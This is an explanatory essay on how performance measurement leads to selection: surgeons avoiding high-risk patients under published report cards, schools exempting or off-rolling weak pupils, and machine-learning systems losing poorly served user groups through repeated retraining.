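Dranove and colleagues also found a benefit. If sick patients gain most from a good hospital, report cards can help by directing them there. Heart attack patients within each hospital in New York and Pennsylvania became more alike in their medical histories, as they would if sicker and healthier people were going to different hospitals. At teaching hospitals, the study's proxy for high-quality hospitals, prior-year costs for heart attack patients rose by about 15% relative to other hospitals in the two states.

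Bypass patients show a similar pattern. Their average severity fell by nearly a fifth at non-teaching hospitals and stayed about the same at teaching hospitals. But non-teaching hospitals could have caused this simply by refusing sicker patients, so the figures for heart attack patients are better evidence of matching.

Wang and colleagues object that the argument for matching is indirect because it doesn't use the published ratings. In their Pennsylvania data, poorly rated surgeons lost severely ill and less ill patients alike, which gives no sign that report cards directed the sickest people to the best surgeons. Both findings may be right, since the evidence for matching comes from hospitals in the first years of reporting, while Wang and colleagues studied surgeons up to a decade later.

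### What doctors reported

In 1995 Eric Schneider and Arnold Epstein surveyed a random half of the cardiologists and cardiac surgeons in Pennsylvania. According to Wang and colleagues, 63% of the surgeons said report cards had made them less willing to operate on severely ill patients. Among the cardiologists, who refer patients for surgery, 59% said it had become harder to find a surgeon for such patients.

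A New York survey described by Leivaditis and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of publication. Surgeons compared two patients with the same operative risk. One needed a bypass, which would count in the published results, and the other needed repair of a torn aorta, which would not. Sixty-six percent of the surgeons said they would be less likely to operate on the bypass patient.

These answers show that many doctors felt pressure to avoid high-risk patients, but not how many patients surgeons refused, whether another surgeon accepted them, or whether an operation would have helped. Surgeons who disliked the ratings had a reason to exaggerate the damage, and those who had refused patients had a reason to keep quiet about it. The cardiologists' answers are useful because they describe the same problem as seen by the doctors who refer patients to surgeons. But a cardiologist who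 has to call three surgeons instead of one may still get the patient an operation.

### Falling death rates in New York

Supporters of report cards point to how quickly bypass surgery became safer in New York. In a 1994 study, Edward Hannan and colleagues found that the state's risk-adjusted death rate fell by 41% between 1989 and 1992, from 4.17% to 2.45%. Leivaditis and colleagues note that the best, middle and worst thirds of providers all improved.

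Part of this improvement may be an artefact of record-keeping. Vallance, Fearnhead and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of public reporting of surgeons' outcomes on patient selection*, cite an analysis that attributed about 40% of the fall to changes in how hospitals recorded risk factors. If a hospital records more illnesses for the same patients, its expected death rate rises, so its risk-adjusted death rate falls.

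Death rates were also falling in states without report cards. *The effects of New York's bypass surgery provider profiling* (Peterson, DeLong and colleagues, 1998) used Medicare data to compare New York with the nation. Deaths after bypass surgery fell by 33% among elderly New Yorkers and by 19% nationally, according to *CARDIAC CARE*, California Healthline's news summary of the study. More than half of New York's improvement might have happened without report cards. The share of New Yorkers who went out of state for surgery fell from 12.5% to 11.3%, although critics had suggested that surgeons' caution was driving patients away. Elderly heart attack patients in New York also became more likely to have a bypass, but surgeons could still have been avoiding high-risk patients if, as Dranove and colleagues found, the extra operations went to healthier people. The data end in 1992, soon after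 surgeons' names first appeared in print.

Dranove and colleagues reproduced this favourable result when they looked only at people who had bypass surgery. Deaths within a year fell by about one percentage point in New York and Pennsylvania relative to other states. But among all heart attack patients, including those who had no surgery, deaths did not fall. The researchers conclude that bypass patients did better because surgeons were choosing healthier ones.

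In their own figures, deaths fell by about one percentage point both among bypass patients who had been in hospital the year before and among those who had not, so the shift towards patients without a recent admission cannot explain the improvement. Either surgeons were also selecting patients on features that the insurance records do not show, or surgery was getting better.

There is some evidence that hospitals responded to the report cards by improving care. Zhang describes a New York hospital that reviewed its bypass programme after they came out and found that its most skilled surgeon was fully booked with planned operations, leaving most of the urgent cases to two colleagues with little training in adult heart surgery. The hospital hired another surgeon to take on some of the planned operations, gave the difficult cases to its best surgeon and asked the other two to stop performing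 bypasses. Changes like these would save lives without excluding any patients.

A later comparison of US regions, Hannan's *Provider profiling and quality improvement efforts in coronary artery bypass graft surgery*, also favours reporting. It found lower risk-adjusted death rates in regions that published results or ran formal improvement programmes. New Jersey was the only region to start such a programme between 1994 and 1999, and the only one where the adjusted rate fell significantly in that time. But like the 1994 study of New York, the comparison followed only patients who had surgery.

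### Bowel cancer surgery in England

In June 2013 the English National Health Service began publishing, for each bowel cancer surgeon, the share of patients who died within 90 days of a planned operation to remove the cancer. To check whether surgeons were avoiding high-risk patients, Vallance and colleagues used a national audit of everyone diagnosed with the disease, 111,431 people over four years, including those who never had surgery.

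| | Before publication | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all patients who had major surgery | 63.3% | 63.2% |
| Share of those operations classed as urgent or emergency, and so unpublished | 15.5% | 15.6% |
| Predicted deaths after planned surgery | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Actual deaths after planned surgery | 2.8% | 2.1% |
| Deaths after urgent or emergency surgery | 15.3% | 15.6% |
| Deaths within six months of diagnosis, no major surgery | 32.6% | 32.1% |

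Surgeons operated on the same share of patients as before, and those patients were at the same predicted risk. Surgeons also didn't protect their figures by reclassifying planned operations as urgent or by sending more patients to other hospitals. Deaths after planned surgery fell faster than the existing trend. The share of planned-surgery patients whose cancer had spread fell from 9.6% to 7.2%, the only change that might suggest avoidance, but this share was also falling elsewhere in Europe and in the United States.

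Surgeons probably did not reduce deaths by replacing patients who looked frail with others who appeared equally ill on paper, though this could also have kept predicted risk stable while deaths fell. The fall in deaths after planned surgery amounts to about 180 fewer deaths among the 25,905 patients who had it after publication began. If those deaths had instead occurred among the 17,871 patients who had no major surgery, that group's death rate would have risen by about one percentage point, but it fell by half a point, as the last row of the table shows.

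The study has no comparison region, so something else could have caused the improvement. It also tests a smaller change than the one in New York, because the audit had been publishing death rates for whole hospital trusts since 2010. Even so, it is good evidence that naming surgeons need not lead them to avoid patients. Yet almost all of the 293 English bowel surgeons in a survey were concerned that colleagues might avoid high-risk patients. This contrast is a reason for caution about the American surveys too.

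### Coronary stenting

Studies of angioplasty also report avoidance of high-risk patients. In this procedure, doctors now usually leave a small mesh tube, or stent, in the artery to hold it open. New York began publishing results for angioplasty in 1995, and Massachusetts did in 2003.

*Association of public reporting for percutaneous coronary intervention with utilization and outcomes* (Joynt, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2012) compared Medicare patients who had heart attacks in New York, Massachusetts and Pennsylvania with those in seven nearby states without public reporting. According to NEJM Clinician, 37.7% of patients in the reporting states had percutaneous coronary intervention (PCI) in 2010, compared with 42.7% in the other states. After adjustment for patients' risk, the odds of having PCI were 18% lower in the reporting states. But overall mortality among heart attack patients did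 not differ between the two groups of states, so many of the missed procedures may have offered little benefit.

The gap was wider among the most seriously ill, including those in cardiogenic shock, when the heart can no longer pump enough blood to the body. For these patients, going without the procedure may well be fatal. Kelham, Wragg and Jones (2019), in *Public reporting of PCI operator outcomes*, describe another study, of more than 80,000 heart attack patients, that found the same pattern and also found that patients in reporting states were more likely to die in hospital. They add that after New York excluded shock patients from its published results, more of these patients had the procedure and fewer died. Almost two-thirds of the stenting specialists who answered a survey in New York and Massachusetts said they had avoided the procedure at least twice because they feared it would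 hurt their published results.

Singh, Mendirichaga and colleagues (2019) report in *Association between Public Reporting of Outcomes* that shock patients had 50% lower odds of receiving mechanical support for their circulation, such as a balloon pump, in the reporting states of New York and Massachusetts than in five nearby states. This figure depends heavily on statistical adjustment. Among matched patients, 32.2% received support in the reporting states and 36.4% in the others, a reduction in the odds of only about 17%. Patients with shock were more likely to die in the reporting states, but there was no difference among those whose shock came with a heart attack.

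British results are again more favourable. Kelham and colleagues summarise their group's study of more than 120,000 patients who had stenting in London between 2005 and 2015. Deaths within 30 days fell by 35% after individual doctors' results began to be published, even though patients were becoming older and sicker. The researchers saw no sign of avoidance, but they counted only people who had the procedure. Some doctors may still have been turning very sick patients away, in which case the number treated would otherwise have grown even more.

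### Why the studies disagree

A 2026 review by Leivaditis and colleagues concluded that public reporting has modestly improved outcomes and has also led doctors to avoid high-risk patients. Both can be true, but the review is a narrative one that did not formally assess bias, and it does not settle why some studies find avoidance and others don't. The findings differ partly because the studies counted different people.

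| Study | Treatment | People counted | Avoidance found? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peterson and colleagues | Bypass, New York | Elderly heart attack patients (for access to surgery) and elderly surgery patients (for deaths) | No |
| Dranove and colleagues | Bypass, New York and Pennsylvania | All elderly heart attack patients | Yes |
| Vallance and colleagues | Bowel cancer surgery, England | Everyone diagnosed | No |
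| Joynt and colleagues | Stenting, three US states | All elderly heart attack patients | Yes |
| Kelham and colleagues | Stenting, London | Patients who had stenting | No |

Studies that count only treated patients can easily miss avoidance, because their data leave out the people whom doctors refuse. This largely explains why Dranove and colleagues, using the same insurance records, found that deaths fell among bypass patients but not among heart attack patients. For the same reason, the London results should carry less weight than the bowel cancer results. But Vallance and colleagues counted everyone and still found no avoidance, so the choice of which patients to count cannot fully explain why some studies find none.

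The urgency of treatment probably matters too. Before a planned operation, a surgical team that wants a better score has time to test the patient's fitness and book an intensive care bed. Vallance and colleagues suspect that such preparation explains why deaths fell after planned bowel surgery but not after emergency surgery. With a patient in shock, a doctor has few ways to improve the odds and must decide quickly whether to treat. Accepting a patient in shock also affects a doctor's score much more. In the data that Singh and colleagues used, more than 40% of shock patients died in hospital. If a doctor has 100 patients and a 2% death rate, accepting one more patient with a 45% chance of dying raises the expected rate to about 2.4%, before any risk adjustment. But Dranove and colleagues found avoidance in bypass surgery, which is mostly planned, so avoidance can occur without urgency.

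Naming individual surgeons may strengthen the incentive to avoid high-risk patients. A hospital can improve its overall rate by giving its riskiest patients to its best surgeon, but that surgeon's own rate may suffer. New York published hospitals' rates before surgeons' rates, which allowed Zhang to test this using heart attack patients who arrived through the emergency department and then had a bypass. Hospitals in Manhattan and Brooklyn did more to match risky patients with their better surgeons after hospital rates came out, and the effect weakened once surgeons' rates were public. Zhang found no effect across the state, and attributes the local effect partly to stronger competition between hospitals.

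England also names its surgeons, so the consequences of a bad score may matter more than whose name is on it. Kelham and colleagues suggest that doctors in the National Health Service feel less pressure than American doctors whose patients can go elsewhere, though they point out that few people choose their doctor in an emergency. American surgeons with bad scores can lose referrals and places in insurers' networks. No study has varied these consequences while holding the treatment and the method of counting constant, so this explanation is still a conjecture.

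There is a little evidence on report cards that also count patients who don't have surgery. In the early 1990s, California and Wisconsin reported deaths by illness instead of by operation, so refusing to operate would not remove a patient from the count. Dranove and colleagues found no robust evidence that surgery there shifted towards healthier patients, and readmissions with heart failure fell by 0.6 percentage points relative to states without report cards. They doubt that doctors paid much attention to these reports, because the reports relied on less detailed hospital records, but they recommend testing the same approach with better clinical data.

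## Selection in schools, job training and physician networks

A heart surgeon can keep a published death rate low by declining to operate on high-risk patients. State schools usually have to take the children who live nearby, but their staff have some say over which pupils sit a test and which are still enrolled when the government counts them. Job training centres choose among applicants. Groups of doctors can change their membership, and therefore whose patients count towards the average. Evidence from these services can help show whether selection also occurs outside surgery.

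### Disability labels in Florida

In the 1996–97 school year, Florida introduced the Florida Comprehensive Assessment Test and used the results to identify low-performing schools. Pupils in most disability categories, including learning disability, did not count toward a school's score. A school could therefore raise its score by reclassifying a weak pupil as learning disabled.

Figlio and Getzler (2002), in *Accountability, Ability and Disability*, looked for this in the records of pupils from kindergarten to eighth grade in six large counties between 1991 and 1999. They compared each pupil's classification before and after testing began, which removes fixed differences between pupils. A pupil's chance of being in an exempt category rose by 5.6 percentage points. After allowing for the existing upward trend, they found a rise of 1.0 point for better-off pupils and 4.9 points for pupils poor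 enough to receive free lunches, who tend to score lower. Pupils with weak maths scores the year before were also more likely to move into an exempt category, especially in high-poverty schools.

These estimates look too large, because the share of all pupils in exempt categories rose only from 8.8% in the last year before testing to 10.8% three years later, and it was already rising before testing began.

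A smaller figure in the same study is more convincing. Fourth grade was the first year in which a pupil's score counted for the school. Before testing began, 3.3% of low-income third-graders with no exempt disability entered an exempt category the following year. After it began, 3.8% did. The researchers found no significant change among better-off pupils or at the other grades they checked. The increase is only one low-income pupil in 200, but it appears exactly where the incentive begins, which a general trend towards diagnosing more disability would not explain.

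### Suspensions during the tests

Pupils who are suspended on test day also miss the test. The economist David Figlio examined 41,803 incidents at 504 Florida schools in which the school suspended two pupils. Comparing pupils from the same incident controls for much of the difference in their offences. One pupil received a longer punishment in 60% of incidents, according to Education Week's *Suspensions Kept Fla. Low Scorers Out of Tests, Study Says* (2006). Schools punished low scorers more harshly than high scorers all year, but the gap grew substantially during the testing window. The pattern was stronger in grades that took the test, so short tempers late in the school year probably don't explain it.

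The same pressure can also keep weak pupils in class. Figlio and Getzler cite an earlier version of the work, which found that schools suspended low scorers less often and for less time during the "cram period" before the tests.

A spokeswoman for Florida's education department told Education Week that schools no longer had a reason to keep weak pupils away, because since 2002 the state had rewarded improvement instead of overall performance. Whether she was right depends on how the state measures improvement. A weak pupil who is catching up helps the school if the state follows each pupil from one year to the next, but if it compares this year's average with last year's, the school still gains when a weak pupil stays at home. Even an average of individual gains would reward a school for losing the pupils it expects to improve least.

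### Exemptions near a rating threshold in Texas

From 1993 Texas rated every school Low-Performing, Acceptable, Recognized or Exemplary, based mainly on the share of pupils who passed the state tests. From 1994 a school had to meet the standard for its pupils as a whole and also for its white, Hispanic, Black and economically disadvantaged pupils, counting only groups that were large enough. Schools could leave out pupils who were in special education, had limited English, were absent or had recently moved into the district. In the mid-1990s the average school left out about a quarter of its pupils.

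Cullen and Reback (2006), in *Tinkering Toward Accolades*, compared groups of pupils within the same school and year. When a group's expected pass rate was keeping the school from a higher rating, the school exempted more of that group. Exemptions rose by up to 2.3 percentage points for Hispanic pupils and 3.9 points for Black pupils, or about 7% and 14% of their usual rates. Exemptions for white pupils showed no similar increase. Texas had set separate targets so that schools would attend to every group, but the targets also gave schools a reason to exempt members of the weakest group.

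The researchers also used the state's rising thresholds, which changed how much a given school could gain from one more exemption. Where that gain had increased sharply, schools were 11% more likely to raise their exemption rate, mainly through special education and absences. But a stronger incentive did not lead to a larger increase in the share of pupils exempted. Cullen and Reback describe all this as "a moderate degree of strategic behavior", which seems fair.

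A study of US states by Hanushek and Raymond found no relationship between strong accountability policies and the total share of pupils in special education. But totals can miss this kind of selection, because a school that moves a weak pupil into special education and keeps a strong one out improves its score without changing its special education rate.

Education Next's *When Does Accountability Work?* offers some evidence of this. David Deming and colleagues followed Texas high school pupils into adulthood, comparing year groups at the same school that had faced different levels of pressure because of the rising thresholds. When a school had a chance of a Recognized rating, its low-scoring pupils were 2.4 percentage points more likely to enter special education between eighth and tenth grade, against a rate of 2% elsewhere. High-scoring pupils became half a percentage point less likely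 to do so.

The relabelled pupils took less demanding courses. Pupils in these year groups who had failed an eighth-grade test were 1.8 percentage points less likely to attend a four-year college and earned $748 a year less at age 25. Schools at risk of the lowest rating mostly responded by teaching their weak pupils more maths. These pupils were 4.7 percentage points more likely to pass the tenth-grade maths test and earned about $300 a year more at 25.

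Deming and colleagues attribute this difference to the number of pupils a school had to shift. Schools near the Recognized threshold had an average of 114 pupils in the year group, and few of them were failing. Schools near the bottom threshold had 212, and many were failing. The formula for removing one member of a group shows how much this matters:

| | School near the Recognized threshold | School near the Acceptable threshold |
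|---|---|---|
| Pupils in the year group | 114 | 212 |
| Pupils who would pass | 88 (77%) | 100 (47%) |
| Pass rate required in 2000 | 80% | 50% |
| Gain from exempting one failing pupil | 0.7 points | 0.2 points |
| Exemptions needed to reach the threshold | 4 | 12 |

The year-group sizes and thresholds are real, but the numbers of pupils passing are invented so that each school falls just under three points short. Finding four pupils to relabel is much easier than finding twelve, and the larger school may well find it simpler to teach the pupils instead.

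Other studies fit this explanation less well. Cullen and Reback found that schools exempted pupils as readily to escape a low rating as to reach a high one. In Florida, high-poverty schools relabelled pupils the most. Part of the disagreement may come from the pupils' ages, because Deming and colleagues studied only high schools, where the decisive test came in tenth grade.

High schools could also keep weak pupils out of the tenth-grade results by holding them back in ninth grade or letting them drop out. Vasquez Heilig and Darling-Hammond (2008), in *Accountability Texas-style*, found that sharp increases in ninth-graders repeating the year or disappearing from school were associated with higher tenth-grade scores and better ratings. This is only a correlation, and other researchers found that the rise in minority pupils repeating ninth grade had begun before the rating system.

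### Pupils who leave English schools before their exams

The Department for Education's *Secondary accountability measures* (2025) lists the main published scores for English secondary schools, including progress across eight qualifications and the share of pupils who achieve at least grade 5 in English and maths. FFT Education Datalab, a research group, explains that these scores count pupils who are on the school's roll in January of Year 11, a few months before they take their GCSE exams at 15 or 16. The scores exclude a pupil who leaves in December, even after more than four years at the school.

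Removing pupils for the school's benefit is known as *off-rolling*. Ofsted's *Inspection information for state-funded schools* (2026), which the English schools inspectorate has used since September, says that leaders are off-rolling if they do any of the following in the school's interests instead of the pupil's:

- remove a pupil from the roll without a formal permanent exclusion, or deliberately break the rules on exclusion
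- stop a pupil attending normally without a formal suspension or exclusion, for instance by imposing a part-time timetable
- press a parent to take a child off the roll
- press a student over 16 to abandon a course

A permanent exclusion for legitimate reasons, with the proper procedure, is not off-rolling. Nor is a transfer that is genuinely best for the pupil.

This definition depends on motive and procedure, so it only partly overlaps with changes in which pupils count in a school's results. It covers an improper part-time timetable, which keeps the pupil in the results, but not a lawful exclusion in Year 10, which removes the pupil from them.

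Inspectors have confirmed individual cases. At Ormiston Denes Academy in Suffolk, some pupils attended a pupil referral unit, which teaches children outside mainstream school, but also remained on the academy's roll. Schools Week reports that the academy removed them at the start of Year 11, just before they would have counted in its results. Ofsted concluded that the decision benefited the school and that the practice was well established there.

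Nobody knows how common this is, partly because schools don't have to record why pupils leave. The Education Policy Institute, a think tank, tracked one year group and found that more than 50,000 pupils, or 8%, had left the state system by Year 11, according to Schools Week. Some of these pupils' families had emigrated, and the figure omits pupils who moved to another state-funded school or to a referral unit, as in Suffolk. FFT Education Datalab (2024) found similar overall rates of departure from mainstream state schools for the year groups that finished in 2019 and 2023.

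In 2019 the institute excluded moves with an apparent family reason and still found that more than 60,000 pupils in one year group had an unexplained exit over five years. According to Tes, the institute cautioned that these exits could not conclusively be called off-rolling, because the data did not show whether a move was in the pupil's interests. The Education Policy Institute found that 6% of schools accounted for 23% of the exits. Families' circumstances alone can't easily explain this concentration, though some schools take in many more troubled pupils than others. These studies describe who left but, unlike the Texas studies, do not compare schools under more and less pressure, so they can't show how many pupils left because of the published scores.

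### Job training centres

The US Job Training Partnership Act funded training for disadvantaged people from 1983 until 2000. Local centres could earn extra money if enough of their trainees found work and earned good wages. The centres had far more eligible people than places and did not have to enrol any particular applicant, so they seem an ideal setting for cream-skimming, which means selecting people who would do well anyway. Cullen and Reback describe research on these centres as the most extensive earlier work on this kind of manipulation.

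James Heckman, Carolyn Heinrich and Jeffrey Smith (2002), in *The Performance of Performance Standards*, found that centres responded to the standards but that cream-skimming made little difference to how much good the programme did. They could separate trainees' later outcomes from the effect of the training because the government had randomly assigned some accepted applicants to training and others to a control group. Trainees' employment and wages soon after the programme were weakly, and sometimes negatively, related to how much the training helped them in the long run.

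This makes the score a poor guide to a centre's value, but it also limits the harm from selection. In the hypothetical heart clinic, the patients with the worst prospects had the most to gain from surgery, so refusing them did a lot of harm. If employable and unemployable trainees gain about equally, a centre that picks the employable ones reduces the total benefit of training only slightly, although the people it turns away still miss out.

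Training staff may not always have wanted to pick the most employable applicants. Heckman, Smith and Christopher Taber (1996), in *What Do Bureaucrats Do?*, followed applicants through a training centre in Corpus Christi, Texas. Caseworkers there favoured less employable applicants, even though this worked against the centre's score. The researchers thought the caseworkers wanted to help the people most in need. The study covered only one centre, and others may have had different staff or tighter budgets.

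### Expensive doctors and the Medicare Shared Savings Program

Since 2012, groups of American doctors and hospitals have been able to join the Medicare Shared Savings Program. Medicare sets a spending target for the patients who mainly use a group's doctors. If the group spends less than the target and meets quality standards, Medicare pays it part of the difference. The group is in effect judged on average spending per patient. When a doctor leaves the group, that doctor's patients usually leave the calculation too, though they may notice no change in their care.

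In *Performance in the Medicare Shared Savings Program After Accounting for Nonrandom Exit* (2019), Adam Markovitz and colleagues used a 20% sample of Medicare patients from 2008 to 2014 to study which doctors left the programme. Doctors at the 99th percentile of spending had a 30.4% chance of leaving, compared with 13.8% for doctors in the middle.

With the usual method, which compares patients inside and outside the programme over time, the programme appeared to save $118 per patient per quarter. The researchers then used the share of nearby doctors who had joined, which affects whether a patient's doctor takes part but should not depend on that doctor's own costs. This method gave an estimated cost increase of $5, with a margin of error running from a $51 saving to a $62 increase. The usual method also showed fewer hip fractures among the programme's patients. Better-coordinated care is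 unlikely to have caused that, which suggests these patients were healthier to begin with. The difference in hip fractures also disappeared under the second method.

J. Michael McWilliams and colleagues (2020) reached the opposite conclusion in *Savings or Selection?* They found no evidence that changes in the groups' patients explained the savings through 2015, or that groups systematically manipulated which doctors took part. Expensive doctors can leave for many reasons, including retirement, so a high exit rate doesn't show that anyone pushed them out. Neither study settles whether the savings were real.

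Medicare's rules remove some of the incentive. Medicare recalculates a group's target when the list of member practices changes, so dropping an expensive practice lowers the target along with the spending. But the list contains practices, not individual doctors, so the target may not change when an expensive doctor leaves a practice that stays in the group.

From 2017 Medicare began to base targets partly on spending in the surrounding region, which favours groups whose patients already cost less than the regional average. Peter Lyu, Michael Chernew and McWilliams (2023) reported in *Benchmarking Changes and Selective Participation in the Medicare Shared Savings Program* that participation then shifted towards such groups. Medicare has since stopped reducing a group's target when its patients cost more than the regional average, which should make high-cost groups less reluctant to take part,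 but low-cost groups can still receive a higher target.

### Conditions that strengthen selection

| Case | Who controls the count | Basis for predicting outcomes | Reward | Selection found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida disability labels | School staff, with parents | Earlier test scores | Avoiding a low-performing label | Yes, size uncertain |
| Texas exemptions | Mainly school staff | Earlier test scores | Rating thresholds | Yes, moderate |
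| English pupil exits | Schools, parents and local authorities | Earlier test scores | Published results | Confirmed cases, total unknown |
| US job training | Caseworkers | Work history and interviews | Bonus for meeting standards | Little harm; the reverse at one centre |
| Medicare physician groups | Groups and individual doctors | Past spending | Share of savings below a target | Disputed |

Control over entry is not enough to produce selection. Job training staff had more of it than any school, but the clearest evidence of selection comes from schools. Caseworkers' sympathy for weaker applicants probably explains part of this. Teachers presumably care about weak pupils too, but they can believe that a special education place will help a struggling child, as it sometimes does, whereas a caseworker can't believe that sending an applicant home without training will help. Professional norms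 may therefore restrain selection less when the method of exclusion looks like a service.

Selection also depends on how well staff can predict outcomes. A school can use years of test results to guess who will fail, whereas a caseworker meets an applicant briefly and has to guess how they will fare in the local job market.

The evidence on thresholds is the strongest because the Texas studies followed the same schools as the pressure on them changed, rather than comparing services that differ in many ways. A threshold concentrates the incentive to exempt pupils on schools just below it. A school far from any threshold gains nothing from exempting one more pupil, whereas under a plain average every school gains a little.

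Schools that cannot turn pupils away must find other ways to change whose scores count, and each has its own drawbacks. Until 1997, Texas could treat a boy as new to his district, and so exempt him, because he was recorded as Juan Garcia in autumn and John Garcia in spring. Such exemptions fell when the state tightened the rule. Florida later offered disabled pupils vouchers for other schools, so a school that reclassified a pupil as disabled risked losing both the pupil and the funding.

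The No Child Left Behind Act, which extended test-based ratings to every state in 2002, required schools to test at least 95% of pupils and to count those with disabilities. In the table of two Texas schools, the 95% rule would stop the larger school from reaching its threshold by exemptions alone, since it needs to leave out twelve pupils and could leave out only ten. The smaller school could still reach its threshold this way, since it needs to leave out four and could leave out five.

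The Act also judged disabled pupils as a separate group. Figlio and Getzler predicted that schools would add "ringers", such as able pupils with mild dyslexia, to that group to raise its pass rate. Moving these pupils could make both groups appear to improve, as moving patients between cancer stages can.

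## When badly served users leave and the average improves

A speech recogniser can lose the users it serves worst without anyone deciding to exclude them, unlike a surgeon who declines a patient to protect a death rate or a school that takes a pupil off its roll. Suppose most of the recogniser's users are native speakers. Engineers train it to minimise average error, so it fits native speech best. Non-native speakers get worse transcripts, and some stop using it. The engineers then retrain it on recordings from the remaining users, so the next version fits non-native speech even less well, and more non-native speakers leave. Average error can fall throughout, partly because the users with the most errors have left.

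Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, turned this loop into a mathematical model.

### Two groups at −1 and 1

In the model, the number of users in each group changes from one round to the next according to

λ(next round) = λ · ν(R) + b.

Here λ is the group's current number of users, R is the average loss (a measure of error) among them, and b is the number of newcomers per round. The function ν gives the share of users who stay, which falls as their loss rises. After each round, the operator retrains the system to minimise the average loss over current users.

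In the simplest example, everyone in one group needs the answer −1 and everyone in the other needs 1, but the system must give them all the same number, θ. A user's loss is the squared distance between θ and the answer they need, and the share who stay is exp(−loss). The θ with the lowest average loss is the average of what current users need. If the groups are equal in size, this θ is 0, everyone has a loss of 1, and 37% of each group stays. If equal numbers of newcomers then join each group, the groups can remain equal unless something disturbs them.

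The next table shows what happens at other group sizes, with the larger group at 1.

| Larger group's share | θ | Loss, larger group | Loss, smaller group | Larger group who stay | Smaller group who stay | Average loss, current users | Average loss, newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 1 | 37% | 37% | 1 | 1 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 0.64 | 1.44 | 53% | 24% | 0.96 | 1.04 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 78% | 11% | 0.75 | 1.25 |
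| 90% | 0.8 | 0.04 | 3.24 | 96% | 4% | 0.36 | 1.64 |

As the smaller group shrinks, the average loss falls by almost two-thirds among current users but rises by almost two-thirds among newcomers, who are split evenly between the two groups.

A small disturbance grows if retraining pushes the groups apart more strongly than equal numbers of newcomers pull them back towards equality. Hashimoto and colleagues prove a test for k groups that start with equal sizes and equal losses. For a system with a single adjustable number, the test sums the squared slopes of the groups' losses and divides by the curvature of the average loss. The equal point is unstable if the result exceeds k(1 − ν)/(−ν′), where ν is the retention function and ν′ is its slope. In this example the slopes are 2 and −2 and the curvature is 2, which gives (4 + 4)/2 = 4. This exceeds the threshold of 2(1 − e⁻¹)/e⁻¹, or about 3.4,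 so the equal point is unstable.

Tracking a small gap directly leads to the same conclusion. If one group has slightly more users than at the equal point and the other has fewer by the same amount, the gap in the next round is 3/e times as large, so it grows by about 10% per round. Eventually θ approaches 1, and almost nobody leaves the larger group. Only about 2% of the smaller group then stays each round, but the group never disappears because newcomers keep arriving.

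With absolute distance instead of squared distance, the best θ jumps to one group's answer as soon as that group is larger, and no retention function can make the equal point stable. Hashimoto and colleagues also simulated a classifier serving two groups that began with the same size and similar, high accuracy. Random fluctuations were enough to make the groups unequal, and in most runs one group rapidly lost accuracy after about 300 rounds.

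### Training for the worst plausible mixture

An operator who knew each user's group could monitor each group's loss, but many services don't record accent or dialect. Hashimoto and colleagues propose a form of *distributionally robust optimisation* that needs no group labels. The operator minimises the average loss under the worst plausible reweighting of current users, instead of weighting them all equally.

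The operator first chooses α, the smallest group share worth protecting. The permitted reweightings are those within a distance of (1/α − 1)² from the current mixture, measured by chi-squared divergence. They include weightings that count only the members of any one group of that size. The worst-case loss is therefore at least as high as the loss of every such group, so reducing it limits the loss of them all. In practice, training ignores users whose loss is below a cutoff and penalises the square of any excess.

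The researchers prove that if the worst-case loss stays low enough in every round and each group supplies enough of the newcomers, no group's share will fall below α. They acknowledge that the loss condition is hard to verify in practice. In their simulated classification task, the method kept the minority's accuracy at about 80%.

They also tested it on text autocompletion, using 366,361 tweets in African-American English and Standard-American English. They trained systems on five mixtures of the two dialects, with and without the remedy, then asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to retype tweets with a system's help. In 1,000 responses, workers rated their satisfaction and said whether they would use such a system. The researchers used these answers in the retention equation to simulate what would happen over time. The remedy raised the minority's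 median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and its retention from 70% to 85%, while both fell only slightly for the majority.

The experiment supports the remedy less strongly than a field trial would, because nobody left a service and the researchers gave workers tweets in a dialect whether or not they spoke it. The minority also ended up more satisfied than the majority, apparently because workers particularly valued suggestions that completed slang. The training loss did not capture that preference, so part of the gain may be specific to this task.

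Another general weakness of the method is that high losses may come from random noise or an attacker's fake data rather than from a neglected minority. Hashimoto and colleagues advise against using it for loans, criminal justice or admissions, where the people it protects may not be those who have historically faced discrimination.

### Fairness rules that worsen attrition

Requiring equal treatment can backfire, even though it seems a more direct defence. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (Zhang, Khalili and colleagues, 2019) applies the same retention equation to a service that accepts people whose scores pass a threshold, as a lender might. The service has two groups of users with different score distributions. If it could set a separate threshold for each group, one group's error rate would not depend on the other's size.

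Three common fairness rules require the same threshold for both groups, the same acceptance rate, or the same rate of mistakenly accepting unqualified people. Each rule ties the two thresholds together, so the service must compromise between the groups' ideal thresholds. Because the service minimises average error over current users, it sets the compromise closer to the larger group's ideal as that group grows. The smaller group then suffers more errors and more of its members leave, which makes the next compromise worse for them.

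Zhang and colleagues prove that under these rules, if errors drive people away and the distributions of scores stay fixed, a group's share will keep shrinking towards a limit once it starts to shrink. Small differences in retention have large effects on that limit. If equal numbers join each group, but 10% of one group and 20% of the other leave each round, the first group ends up twice as large as the second.

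A fourth rule, requiring equal error rates, keeps the groups' sizes in proportion to their numbers of newcomers, but only if people leave because of errors. If applicants leave because the lender rejects them, equal error rates may not help. A service can also equalise error rates by making more errors for the group it serves well, which preserves the mixture of users without improving anybody's service. Simulations with artificial data and with a standard dataset on adults' incomes agree with the theorems. But the income data contain no record of people leaving a service, so the researchers had to assume how users would behave.

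### When several groups can survive

Saig and Rosenfeld, who showed that average accuracy can rise under a model that never changes, also study retraining. They prove that if the operator always deploys the most accurate model available, only one group survives in every stable outcome. In the two-group example, if s is one group's share, the average loss among current users is 4s(1 − s), which is highest when the groups are equal and zero when either is alone. A single model fits a uniform population best, so a mixed population stays in balance only until something disturbs it. Which group survives can depend on the starting shares and the type of model. The other group disappears completely because Saig and Rosenfeld, unlike Hashimoto and colleagues, assume no independent supply of newcomers.

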